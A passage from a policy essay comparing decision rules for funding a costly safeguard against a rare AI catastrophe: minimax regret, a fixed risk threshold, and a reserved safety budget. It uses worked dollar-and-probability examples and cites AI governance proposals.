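Under minimax regret, the regulator chooses the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret is the difference between an option's result and the best result available in the same circumstances. If the probability is one in 100,000, the safeguard saves an expected $1 million a year, and buying it wastes $199 million. If the probability is one in 100, it saves an expected $1 billion, and not buying it forgoes a net $800 million. The regulator therefore buys the safeguard, because $199 million is the smaller regret.

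With a single safeguard to accept or reject, minimax regret favours buying it whenever the midpoint of the range exceeds the break-even probability, p*. The result is the same as if both ends of the range were equally likely, although the regulator has not assigned a probability to either. The midpoint here is about 0.5 percent. Whoever sets the top of the range therefore largely decides the outcome, and lowering the top from 1 percent to 0.3 percent would reverse the decision.

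The result also depends on how the regulator describes the possibilities. If there are only two, that a catastrophe the safeguard would have stopped happens or that it doesn't, the worst regret from not buying the safeguard is nearly $1 trillion. The rule would then favour any safeguard costing less than $500 billion a year.

Farber discusses a related rule that gives explicit weights to the best and worst cases. In this example, the safeguard passes if the worst case gets a weight of at least one fifth. The weight is no easier to justify than a probability, but readers can see it.

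### A fixed risk threshold

A regulator could instead set a maximum acceptable probability and enforce it regardless of cost. Suppose the limit for a $1 trillion catastrophe is 0.1 percent a year. If the current risk is 0.11 percent, the safeguard lowers it to 0.099 percent, just under the limit. The regulator would require it even though it costs $200 million a year and saves an expected $110 million. If the current risk is 1 percent, the safeguard lowers it only to 0.9 percent. It would save an expected $1 billion a year, but the risk would still exceed the limit, so the company would have to find stronger safeguards or stop.

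This rule makes sense for a loss so great that people won't trade it against money. But applying it requires knowing which side of the limit a system is on, and the regulator's range in the example runs from a hundredth of the limit to ten times the limit.

AI policy already calls for thresholds. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define the point at which severe risks become intolerable. The EU code requires signatories to decide in advance how much risk is acceptable. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) recommend setting limits with a margin of safety. They accept that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes may be only very broad ranges.

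In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West object to letting AI companies choose the limits. They think elected representatives and regulators should decide what risk the public must bear, as they say happened with nuclear power. They cite Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who proposed an upper limit of one death per 10,000 people a year and a design target of one per 100 million.

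Anyone applying Starr's figures to AI would need to be careful. An annual one-in-10,000 chance of human extinction would just meet the upper limit, because each person's annual chance of dying from it would also be one in 10,000. Starr distinguished the risk to an individual from the risk of an event that kills many people at once, and a threshold for AI catastrophes would have to cover both.

### A reserved budget

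The simplest alternative is to set aside part of a safety budget for risks without data. If a government spends $2 billion a year on AI safety and reserves a tenth, it can pay for the $200 million safeguard without estimating a probability. Spending on well-measured risks then cannot use up the whole budget. Break-even analysis does not guarantee this, because a safeguard that passes the test may still lose funding to one with better data.

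But a tenth could easily be too much or too little. Once officials reserve it, they may treat it as a ceiling. Researchers would have a reason to describe their projects as unmeasurable, and the government would still need a way to choose among those projects.

The money may do more good if the government spends some of it on measurement. Suppose the annual probability of a $1 trillion catastrophe is 0.3 percent, and the safeguard is equally likely to remove 1 percent or 19 percent of the risk. Buying it untested would give an average net benefit of $100 million a year. If a test could show which figure was right, the government would buy the safeguard only if it removed 19 percent of the risk. The net benefit would then be $370 million a year in that case and zero in the other, or $185 million on average. The test would therefore be worth up to $85 million for each year the safeguard was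 in use, even though it would provide no information about the probability of a catastrophe.
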